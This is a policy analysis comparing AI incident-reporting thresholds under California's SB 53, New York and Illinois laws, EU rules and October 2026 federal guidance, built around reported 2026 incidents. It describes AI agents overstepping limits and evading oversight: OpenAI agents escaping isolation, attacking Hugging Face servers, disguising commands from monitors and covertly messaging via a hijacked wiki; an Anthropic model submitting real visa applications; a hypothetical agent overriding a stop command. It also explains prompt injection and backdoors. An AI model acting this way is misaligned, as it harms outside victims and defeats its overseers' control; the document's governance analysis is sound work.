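The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 defines a control incident by what the agent did, regardless of any resulting harm. The agent must have taken "significant uninstructed actions" that compromised its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must have been meant to limit the agent's task or ensure human oversight, but the operator need not have stated them explicitly. For example, an agent told to book a flight may not sell the customer's shares to pay for it, even if the operator never explicitly prohibited this.

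A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, so the definition covers internal models. The agencies give examples beyond hacking, such as an agent moving a machine, contacting outsiders or making a payment without permission.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone might hide a command on a web page telling any agent that reads it to send them a customer's files. If an agent obeys, the agencies treat its action as instructed, so it wouldn't be the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has deliberately built into a model, the same way.

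This rule separates two problems that need different solutions. If a model starts breaking rules on its own, its developer may need to change the training. If a criminal tricks the model, the developer may need better protection against malicious text. According to National Law Review, an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates from an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems without instructions.

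When staff first notice something wrong, they may not know who directed the agent, because a hidden command could be in any of the thousands of pages it read. The company should therefore treat the event as a possible control incident until it finds evidence of an attacker. The agencies' term "primary cause" also allows for mixed cases, in which an attacker asks for one file and the agent takes the whole database.

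Under this guidance, a near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The risk is loss of some operator control, so an event can qualify without evidence that anyone could have been hurt. An agent's blocked attempt to use a forbidden network route would probably qualify.

The voluntary definitions could in principle gain legal force. All three states let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's own reporting rules, if the state has designated that standard as substantially equivalent or stricter. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, a guidance document can qualify, and a developer that chooses this option but fails to meet the federal standard breaks California law.

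The October guidance would be a poor federal substitute, however. It is stricter than SB 53 in covering events that injure nobody, but it excludes some events that SB 53 covers. If hackers stole a model's weights and someone died as a result, SB 53 would require a report, but the guidance would not, because no agent had acted without instructions. Illinois also requires a federal substitute to include mandatory independent audits, which the guidance lacks.

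### What triggers each test

The tests become easier to compare when sorted by the kind of event that triggers them.

| Trigger | The three state laws | EU rules | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | A catastrophe, or loss of control that kills or injures someone | Any of the four outcomes in the AI Act | No harm needed |
| Behaviour of the model | Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | No separate test | Control incident |
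| Security breach | Unauthorised access to weights, but only if someone dies or is injured | Serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code of Practice | Only if the agent itself caused it without instructions |
| Risk of harm | Only as part of the deception category | No separate test | Near miss, if a control incident was foreseeable |

A test based on harm is the easiest to apply, because a company can usually tell whether someone has been hospitalized. But it makes reporting depend on luck, since the same mistake may or may not hurt someone. When one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia, the loss-of-control category would have required a report only if someone had been hurt, for instance during a police raid.

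A test based on behaviour can reveal the problem earlier, but it requires more judgement. Staff have to decide what the agent's instructions allowed, whether its actions were significant and whether someone had tricked it. Two companies could disagree in good faith about the same transcript.

### The state tests and the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in was serious by ordinary standards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

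The weights category doesn't apply because nobody has reported a death or injury, and it wouldn't apply even if the agents had used their access to OpenAI's systems to copy a model. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but the loss-of-control category doesn't apply either, because it covers only "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

The catastrophe category doesn't apply either, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests damage of more than $1 billion. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the behaviours the law lists, though, and the stolen code could count as intangible property.

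Deception is the most debatable category. METR's investigators found that agents sometimes disguised their commands. If the agents did this to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, they probably used deceptive techniques against their developer. The exclusion for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company. OpenAI could reply that disguising commands is a normal part of hacking, so a hacking test is bound to elicit it.

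The result then depends on whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the disguises were few, that its monitors still received accurate logs, and that the agents were looking for information about their own test and had no plan to hurt anyone. But hundreds of agents had just attacked a real company without human direction. Agents with the same skills and a different aim could attack a power company, and they would be harder to stop if they hid their commands.

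The case for reporting is stronger than California's decision might suggest, but officials can still reasonably read the law narrowly. It requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, and most of the danger in July came from the agents' hacking. CalMatters reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has since asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

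New York's and Illinois's laws weren't in force in July, but their categories would have produced the same result. New York's law might not have applied at all, because OpenAI might have developed and run its research model entirely outside the state. Hugging Face is based in New York City, but its servers may be elsewhere. Even if the agents had entered a server in New York, lawyers could dispute whether the model was "operating" there or only sending commands to the server.

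### Whether EU duties reach an internal model

The first obstacle to requiring a report under the EU's AI Act is that OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to two parts of the Act that may exclude the model. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and Article 55's reporting duty is tied to market access. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* also describes the duty as starting once a company has placed a model on the market.

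However, the same article requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development" of their models (European Union, 2024), and the Code of Practice similarly covers the whole lifecycle. A regulator could argue that a duty to manage risks during development makes little sense if the company can keep quiet when one of those risks becomes real.

This argument is stronger for a model that a company later sells than for one it never releases. Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory introduction, the duties shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI meant its experiment to be internal, but it didn't stay that way, so the company couldn't rely on this recital with much confidence. On balance, though, Article 2(8) probably excludes the research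 model, because the exclusion covers testing before a model reaches the market and this model never reached it.

OpenAI had publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, two days before the attack began. This could change whether OpenAI had to report the incident. If European customers could already use the model, it was on the market, and the exemption for testing before release no longer covered it. Its minor role might be enough to require a report, because an incident can lead to harm "directly or indirectly".

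The break-in would still have to count as a serious incident, and the AI Act's own definition leaves room for doubt. The break-in caused no known injury and no irreversible failure of critical infrastructure. Copying private code may be serious harm to property, but the owner still has the original. If the agents had accessed personal data, OpenAI might also have had to consider the fundamental right to data protection. The answer is much clearer under the Code of Practice, because an attack on 41 production servers easily fits the description of a serious cybersecurity breach.

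OpenAI's decision to notify the authorities doesn't prove that the law required it to. The company may have thought GPT-5.6 Sol brought the incident within the rules, or it may have reported as a precaution. Reporting was sensible, since silence might later have looked like concealment.

OpenAI filed another European report after its agents took over a German wiki and used it to exchange messages. No monitoring system had caught this, and outside researchers discovered it, according to The Next Web. A duty to report serious incidents doesn't help much if the company hasn't noticed them. OpenAI's view is that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour during training, evaluation or deployment, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS.

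### The federal test, and a harder case from Anthropic

The break-in clearly meets the federal definition of a control incident. OpenAI had told its agents to attack test targets but not Hugging Face, so the attack was uninstructed. The agents also defeated the isolation meant to confine them. The definition covers actions by "one or more" agents, and these all belonged to OpenAI, so the break-in qualifies even though some agents encouraged others through the message board.

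The unauthorised internet access in May would have counted too. The failed attempts to get online through the rebuilt service in July would have been near misses, since a successful attempt was easy to foresee. But the guidance didn't exist until October, and it wouldn't have obliged OpenAI to report any of this.

Anthropic's break-ins are harder to classify, because the models were told they were in a simulation and instructed to break into the target. On a strict reading of the definition, these weren't control incidents, because the operator had directed the attacks. However, the agencies' examples of what a control incident might involve include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error, and Anthropic would never have knowingly allowed an attack on a real company. But if the models believed what they had been told, the failure was mainly Anthropic's. A definition that depends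 on instructions can leave out incidents caused by faulty instructions.

| Test | Does the Hugging Face break-in meet it? | Words that decide the result |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: weights and loss of control | No | "death or bodily injury" |
| State laws: catastrophe | No | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
| State laws: deception | Arguable, though California officials put the incident below the threshold | "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
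| EU AI Act: internal research model | Probably not | The exemption for testing before a model reaches the market |
| EU AI Act: GPT-5.6 Sol | Possibly | "directly or indirectly", and "serious" harm |
| EU Code of Practice: GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, if it was on the European market | A serious cybersecurity breach |
| Federal guidance: control incident | Yes, but reporting is voluntary | "uninstructed" |

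### Two easier cases

Some events are much simpler. Suppose that in 2027 a chemical plant in Antwerp uses a frontier model, on sale in Europe and the United States, as an agent to run its pumps. An operator tells the agent to stop, but it overrides the command so that it can meet a production target. Chlorine escapes and permanently damages two workers' lungs.

The developer would have to report this in all three states, because loss of control of its model has caused bodily injury. California's law covers any critical safety incident involving the developer's frontier models, wherever the plant is. New York's law would apply because the model is also in use there. Under EU rules, the workers' injuries count as serious harm to health. The event is also a control incident, because the agent took a significant action against its operator's instructions.

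If a maintenance email had contained an attacker's hidden instruction to ignore the operator, the European result would be the same, because the workers' injuries would be just as serious. The three states would probably still require a report, because their laws don't exclude losses of control caused by outsiders. But the federal agencies wouldn't treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent would have acted on an adversary's instruction.

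Suppose an office manager asks the same model to summarise a lease, then notices and corrects a wrong end date in the summary. The developer has nothing to report under any of these tests, because nobody was harmed and the model didn't deceive its developer or break through a control. The model also stayed within its task, so the mistake isn't a near miss under the federal guidance. If the model had written to the landlord unasked to end the lease, that could be a control incident, because it would have contacted an outsider without permission. The developer still wouldn't have to report it to California.

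## How reporting thresholds are chosen

California's legislature chose its high threshold deliberately. While considering SB 53, lawmakers limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California Assembly (2025) analysis. They also made one part of the test easier to meet by lowering the number of deaths used to define a catastrophic risk. A July 2025 Assembly analysis described such a risk as one that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and by September the number of deaths was 50.

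If a reporting threshold is too high, the authorities never hear about events that could have warned them, such as the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026. Company staff spend their time on reports nobody needs if the threshold is too low, and officials may overlook an important report among hundreds of trivial ones.

### A rule for deciding what to report

Decision theory gives a simple way to balance these two mistakes. Let p be the probability that an event reveals a real hazard, a fault that could cause serious harm if nobody fixes it. Let C be the loss from a needless report and M the loss from a missed hazard.

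If the company reports the event, it wastes C whenever there was no hazard, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. Reporting is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + M)

Suppose missing a hazard is 50 times as bad as filing a needless report. An event is then worth reporting if its chance of revealing a hazard is above 1/51, or about 2%. An event with a 3% chance meets this threshold, even though 97 out of 100 such reports would be needless.

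The probability concerns the hazard, not the harm already done. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. The harm was close to zero, but the event clearly revealed a hazard, because the model had used a live government service in place of a test. Anthropic told the government about it, as the rule would recommend.

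A larger example shows how the rule affects the number of reports. Suppose a company has 1,000 unusual events in a year. Ten have a 40% chance of revealing a hazard, 90 have a 3% chance and the other 900 have a 0.5% chance. On average, the events would reveal 11.2 hazards.

| Events the company reports | Reports | Hazards reported | Hazards missed | Total cost (C = 1, M = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
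| None | 0 | 0 | 11.2 | 560 |
| Those with a 40% chance | 10 | 4 | 7.2 | 366 |
| Those with a 3% chance or more | 100 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 318 |
| All | 1,000 | 11.2 | 0 | 989 |

The 2% threshold gives the lowest cost, even though about 93 of the 100 reports reveal nothing. A politician who saw only that second figure might wrongly conclude that the threshold was too low.

The rule also shows why companies left to themselves will report too little, because the company pays for writing the report while most of the harm from a missed hazard may fall on other people. If the company expects to bear only 5 of the 50 units, its cut-off rises to 1/6, or about 17%, and it will report none of the 90 events with a 3% chance.

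### Why the numbers are hard to estimate for AI

Nobody has a good estimate of M, the harm from a missed hazard, because the worst outcomes that the laws are meant to prevent haven't happened. A missed hazard might lead to an afternoon of repairs or thousands of deaths. If M is 10 times C, the cut-off is about 9%, and if M is 1,000 times C, it is about 0.1%. Sensible people could disagree this much about M and therefore want very different laws.

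The probabilities are uncertain too, because public records don't show how often similar events have revealed something dangerous. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). A separate count by the OECD reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. The OECD searches news reports and the database relies on public submissions, so both counts partly measure how much attention AI gets. Neither includes the harmless events needed to calculate a rate.

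Even counts of serious events at a few companies are uncertain. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder who criticised the federal guidance writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026. His own count is over 80. It may be too high because his company sells security services, but the companies also have a reason to disclose few cases.

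Companies would learn more by combining their records, but this is difficult while each company describes events differently. Participants in NIST's workshop recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. Even good records become outdated quickly, because a rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor two months later.

A law that told companies to report any event with a 2% chance of revealing a hazard would be unworkable, because two companies could estimate the chance for the same event at 1% and 10%, and a court couldn't easily say which was wrong. Lawmakers instead list events, outcomes or behaviours that staff can recognise. The rule is still useful for checking such a list. If officials think an agent's unauthorised internet access reveals a real hazard one time in five, they should list it under almost any plausible value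 of M.

### What other industries must report

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries. They found that mandatory reports usually concern serious harm, while companies and their employees mostly report near misses voluntarily. The US rules for medical devices and nuclear plants are partial exceptions.

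| Industry | What companies must report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Accidents that cause death, serious injury or substantial damage, and listed events such as a fire in flight | Mostly voluntary |
| Medical devices | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused | Mandatory for a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again |
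| Nuclear plants | Listed events, such as a shutdown that the plant's safety rules require | Mandatory for conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working |
| Automated vehicles | Crashes with a listed outcome, such as a death or an airbag deployment | Not covered |

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplements mandatory accident reports with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to describe mistakes and close calls. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish them. The system received over two million reports between its start in 1975 and 2023, an average of roughly 40,000 a year.

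Voluntary reports can reveal a new danger but can't show how common it is, since people report only what they notice and think worth the trouble. One of the few good estimates of coverage is that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's systems.

That figure is high partly because the FAA collects reports from several sources. Most reports of these collisions came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. The attack on Hugging Face also came to light because the victim noticed something the developer had missed. An AI reporting system should therefore make it easy for customers, cloud companies and victims to send reports.

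American railways tried to copy the aviation system, with much less success. NASA runs their programme too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

AI companies may behave more like the railways. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. A pilot who reports a mistake gains some protection from punishment, whereas an AI engineer who reports one may reveal an employer's secrets and get nothing in return. A voluntary system for AI would need to offer engineers similar protection.

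### Medical devices and nuclear plants

The malfunction rule for medical devices could be a useful model for AI. Suppose an infusion pump delivers ten times the correct dose while a nurse is testing it without a patient attached. Even though nobody was hurt, the manufacturer would have to report the malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Similarly, if an agent broke into a research server, its developer could ask what would probably happen if it next broke into a system where the harm could be greater, such as a hospital's server.

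The rule produces many reports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million about medical devices each year, far more than its experts can investigate individually. These reports can still leave gaps because few come from patients and doctors, who see what the devices do in practice. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the agency's central database under mandatory rules.

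People who use AI products are also unlikely to contact a regulator. In a European Commission poll of consumers who'd had a problem with a product, 81% told the shop or service provider and only 10% told a government agency. Most complaints about a dangerous chatbot will probably go to the company that runs it, and regulators will hear about them only if the company passes them on.

Hospital records suggest that a threshold set at major harm would leave out almost all reported incidents. In one study of reported safety incidents, 82% caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

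A medical device manufacturer may sell thousands of identical pumps for years, so it can estimate how often each fault occurs, but an AI developer may replace a model before it has seen a rare fault twice.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires American plants to report some conditions that caused no harm, such as a fault that could have disabled an emergency cooling system. In 2000 it narrowed its rules to reduce reports of events with little or no safety significance.

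Countries also filter nuclear reports before sharing them internationally. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires members of its incident reporting system to set up a national system first, so that each country can pass on the events others could learn from. AI developers could use a similar arrangement, in which each company records every event, the state receives the significant ones, and other developers receive the lessons.

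An AI version of the nuclear list would be harder to write. Engineers know which systems keep a reactor safe, so they can say in advance which failures matter. The NRC also stations inspectors at each plant, who might notice an event the operator failed to report. AI developers have only recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators aren't government inspectors.

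### Automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has changed its threshold as it gained experience. In 2021, it ordered companies to report crashes involving vehicles that can drive themselves in some conditions, and crashes involving less capable driver-assistance systems. According to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), companies had to report a self-driving vehicle's crash if it caused any injury or property damage, so even a scratched bumper counted.

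NHTSA amended this Standing General Order in April 2025, effective June 16. A self-driving crash that damages only property now requires a report only if the damage exceeds $1,000. This raised the threshold, since any amount of damage counted before, although FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) describes it as an added requirement. More serious outcomes, such as a death, a struck pedestrian or a vehicle towed away, still require a report whatever the damage costs.

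The amendment also removed several needless reporting requirements. According to a notice in the Federal Register, companies no longer have to report a crash that another company has reported unless they have different information. They also don't have to update a report when nothing has changed, or send a monthly report when they have had no crashes. They report the most severe crashes individually within days and the less severe ones monthly.

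NHTSA warns that totals in some of its charts may exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies can report the same one. An AI incident could easily produce duplicate reports too, from the model's developer, the company that built an agent with it and the company whose server the agent damaged. Giving each incident a shared reference number would let officials keep every report but count the incident only once.

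Too little reporting may still be a problem. Consumer Reports' *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that the amendment dropped some useful reporting and did little about companies that report too few crashes. The order also leaves out near misses. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits nobody, the company doesn't have to report it, however dangerous the fault.

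The vehicle rule's reporting trigger would work well for AI because it doesn't require anyone to establish cause first. According to NHTSA, a company must report a qualifying crash if the automated system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, requires that a model materially contribute to the harm, which could take months to establish. An AI law could require a report whenever an agent had access to a computer system shortly before someone found serious damage there, and leave the question of cause to the investigation.

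AI incidents are harder to recognise than crashes, which happen at a specific time and place and usually have a witness. An AI agent, for example, can copy a file without anyone noticing.

### How companies use vague wording

A well-chosen threshold can still fail if its wording is unclear. When NHTSA didn't clearly specify which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that their cars had defects or gave confusing answers. One insisted that an issue wasn't related to safety and later recalled cars because of it.

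Data breach laws are a more precise example. Some American states didn't require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, because a thief usually can't read it. Some companies didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

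SB 53 excludes deception from its reporting requirement when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it. A company could abuse this exclusion by describing almost any test so broadly that a surprising deception looks intended. Requiring the company to write down before each test which behaviour it is trying to elicit would make this much harder.

### Proposals to change the AI thresholds

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara notes that existing reporting duties revealed none of the recent incidents to the public, which learned of them only through independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own announcements and the companies their agents attacked.

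Of his two changes, California mainly needs the wider list of events, because SB 53 already covers internal models. Adding training and evaluation would do more in the EU, where the AI Act may exclude a model that never reaches the market.

Adding the words "near miss" to SB 53 might not be enough. Three of the law's four categories require harm to a person, so a near miss under those would be an event that almost harmed someone. OpenAI could argue that its agents never came close to injuring anyone at Hugging Face. California could avoid this argument by adding a category based on behaviour, like the federal definition of a control incident.

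California's proposals may go in this direction. In November 2026, the state published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement does not specify which additional events would count. Newsom had earlier asked for ways to include loss-of-control incidents like the recent hacks, so these are the most likely additions.

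The recommendations aren't binding and would need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly with lawmakers to put "full incident reporting" into law.

The proposed testing would also make a lower threshold easier to enforce. Licensed verification organisations would give the state their unredacted findings, so officials could check whether a company had reported the incidents its testers knew about.

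A lower threshold would bring the state more reports to triage, which means deciding which ones need attention first. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues list how California triages information about AI incidents among the early choices that will affect how it manages risks for years.

In the TechRadar figures, about half of the incidents from July to October reached someone outside the company. A rule covering those incidents would have produced roughly 15 to 40 reports in four months, depending on whether there were 30 or 80 incidents in total. That is about one or two reports a week, few enough for a small office to read each one carefully.

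Near misses could be far more numerous than incidents. In healthcare, by one estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, even 15 incidents would come with 4,500 near misses, or more than 250 a week. The ratio for AI may be very different, but the state would be unwise to require a full report of every near miss before it knows what that ratio is.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) focus more on who has to report. Their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a Cornell University research group, argues that New York's RAISE Act can't effectively monitor risks from open models and AI agents. They describe University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Anyone can run such models on their own computers, so the original developer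 may never learn of an incident.

One proposal is to judge an AI system's risk by its autonomy, its access to tools and where people use it, as well as by the computing used to train it. The same proposal would extend reporting duties along the supply chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that deploy it. For example, a company that gives a small open model control of a bank account would have to report an unauthorised payment, even if the model was trained with far less computing than the threshold in frontier AI laws.

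This approach would cover many more companies, most of which have no safety staff. Its criteria are also harder to apply than a count of computing operations, because an agent's autonomy can change whenever a customer edits its permissions. A limited version could start with agents that can move money, control machinery or change important records without a person's approval.

Dixon and Frase first proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, then set out what a mandatory report should contain in *AI Incidents* (2025). *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and argues for a mandatory system for incidents after deployment. That system would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never deployed the research model responsible to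 the public. The events of 2026 are a strong reason to begin reporting duties during training.

Wei and Heim add that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, and suggest that policymakers may need separate ones. A company that expects a fine will write a cautious report with a lawyer's help, but investigators learn most from a frank one. Separate systems would suit AI, with mandatory reports of serious incidents going to a regulator and reports of near misses going to a body that can't impose fines.

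### The case against lower thresholds

Industry groups have opposed incident reporting before. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers seem to have resolved the industry's main objection to a bill on AI in critical infrastructure when they removed its reporting system. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that SB 53 would make developers spend significant time and resources on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms.

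The complaint is weaker for near misses than for risk assessments, since a near miss has actually happened. But reporting near misses still takes staff time. If each report takes ten hours, a company with 100 near misses a year needs about half of one employee's time. A start-up with eight engineers would notice that far more than OpenAI would.

Tiered reporting can reduce this burden by asking for less information about less serious events. NHTSA's order does this, and the EU's Code of Practice gives companies between two and 15 days to report depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Tiers make sense under the decision rule because, if a short entry is a tenth as burdensome as a full report, C falls from 1 to 0.1 and the cut-off falls from about 2% to about 0.2%.

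Officials also learn less from a short entry. If they recognised only half of the hazards they would find in full reports, the cut-off would be about 0.4%, which is still low enough to include many events that wouldn't justify a full report.

An AI system with three tiers might look like this:

| Event | What the company sends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people or property, or unauthorised access to an outside system | A full report on each event | Agents break into another company's servers |
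| A broken control with no known effect on outsiders | A short entry in a monthly list | An agent reaches the internet from a closed test but does nothing there |
| A blocked attempt to break a control | An automatic monthly count, with details of any new method | A firewall stops an agent from leaving its test environment |

A start-up that spent 15 minutes on each of 100 short entries would need 25 hours a year instead of 1,000. It could also save time by using one form for every government. American companies already face at least 45 federal requirements, from 22 agencies, to report cybersecurity incidents, and some requirements overlap. For spills and railway accidents, the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes a single report and passes it to the right agencies.

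Companies could misuse the tiers by placing a serious event in the monthly list. Auditors would need to check a sample of the short entries, and a company should have to move an entry to a higher tier if it later discovers that outsiders were affected.

Another objection is that companies afraid of penalties will report everything. Officials could then have as much trouble finding the important reports as OpenAI's staff had with their alerts. A company might also hide an embarrassing incident among dozens of trivial ones. It would help if officials published examples of what not to report and penalized companies only for failing to report serious events. Officials could also require companies to rank their reports by severity. They would then know where to start and could hold a company responsible for a misleading ranking.

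Some over-reporting may be worth accepting at first. NHTSA began with a very low threshold and raised it after four years of reports. California could collect reports of near misses for a year or two, then stop requiring the types that had never proved useful. Starting with a high threshold would make it harder to learn which types are useful, because officials wouldn't receive reports of events below it.

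Security experts may worry about what the reports contain, because a good description of how an agent escaped also shows how to help another one escape, and a government database of such descriptions would attract spies. According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's workshop raised a related concern that the prompts and tool records investigators need can contain sensitive information.

California already deals with part of this problem by exempting SB 53 incident reports from public records requests and allowing redactions in the versions sent to legislators and the governor (CalMatters, 2025). The state could go further by leaving the most sensitive technical records with the company, as long as the company preserves them and lets investigators see them.

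Secrecy also carries risks, since other developers can't fix a weakness they don't know about. From 2027, California will publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. Anonymity protects companies, but the summary could arrive many months after a competitor needed the warning. It would be better to warn other developers privately as soon as the affected company has a fix, and sooner if their models are already at risk.

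The hardest objection to answer is that a low threshold may discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more events, write more reports and look worse than a careless competitor. Hoefer points out that a frank report of what engineers knew, and when, would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The legal risk is already real, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week that the state published its recommendations.

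Wei and Heim cite evidence that companies worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid incident reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to submit. Legal protection for honest reports would also help, but neither measure will make a company look for problems it doesn't want to find.

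Lawmakers would therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting. The law could set minimum standards for recording what agents do, let auditors test whether the monitors work, and punish a company more severely when an outsider discovers an incident that proper monitoring would have caught. Officials should also avoid ranking companies by how many near misses they report, because a high number may mean a company is careful.

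AI regulators should probably not copy NHTSA's decision to stop collecting monthly reports that list no crashes. A car company with no crashes has little to report, and it would struggle to hide a serious crash for long. But if an AI developer runs thousands of agents and reports no near misses for six months, officials should check whether its monitors are working.

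## Reporting deadlines, recipients and follow-up

A developer's incident report can come too late to help anyone. Time passes before the company detects the incident, before it tells a regulator or the people affected, and before the public hears about it. Hoefer sees at least three separate delays in the case of the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia.

Most legal deadlines limit only the time between detecting an incident and reporting it. Suppose two companies' AI agents each break into a customer's systems on March 1, and both companies must report within 15 days of detection. One company detects the break-in the next day and reports it on March 20, three days late. The other detects its break-in on September 1 and reports it on September 5. Only the first company has broken the rule, although the second company's report arrived more than five months later.

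### Deadlines in the AI laws

| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering a critical safety incident |
| California SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses this risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it |
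| EU Code of Practice, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code, a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

Illinois, like New York, starts its clock at reasonable belief.

The European code allows less time to report a power failure than a death, because a failure can still be spreading when the report arrives and officials may be able to limit it. California's 24-hour rule has a similar purpose. That warning goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency. If an AI agent had opened the wrong valves at a waterworks, for example, the people who could warn residents would need to know that day.

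California's 15-day deadline for other incidents is long when a model is still training. OpenAI's research model kept learning to get around its restrictions while its route to the internet stayed open. If a regulator heard about such a problem on day 15, the model could already be more dangerous than when staff first noticed the problem.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much shorter limit, with developers notifying a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. Before deployment, each developer would write a "national security case" for its system, and any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident.

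A 24-hour limit takes time from the engineers who understand the incident while they are trying to stop it, and what they believe on the first day may be wrong. The European code addresses this by spreading the information over several reports, the first of which can be brief. The company then updates officials at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

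### What data-breach and cybersecurity rules do

Older rules on data breaches and cyberattacks mostly give companies less time than California does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to tell its national data protection authority. If it doesn't have all the details by then, it can send them in stages. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

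NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed that date.

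The American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It requires companies to report a major cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Companies don't have to comply until a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, takes effect. CISA missed the original October 2025 date for that rule.

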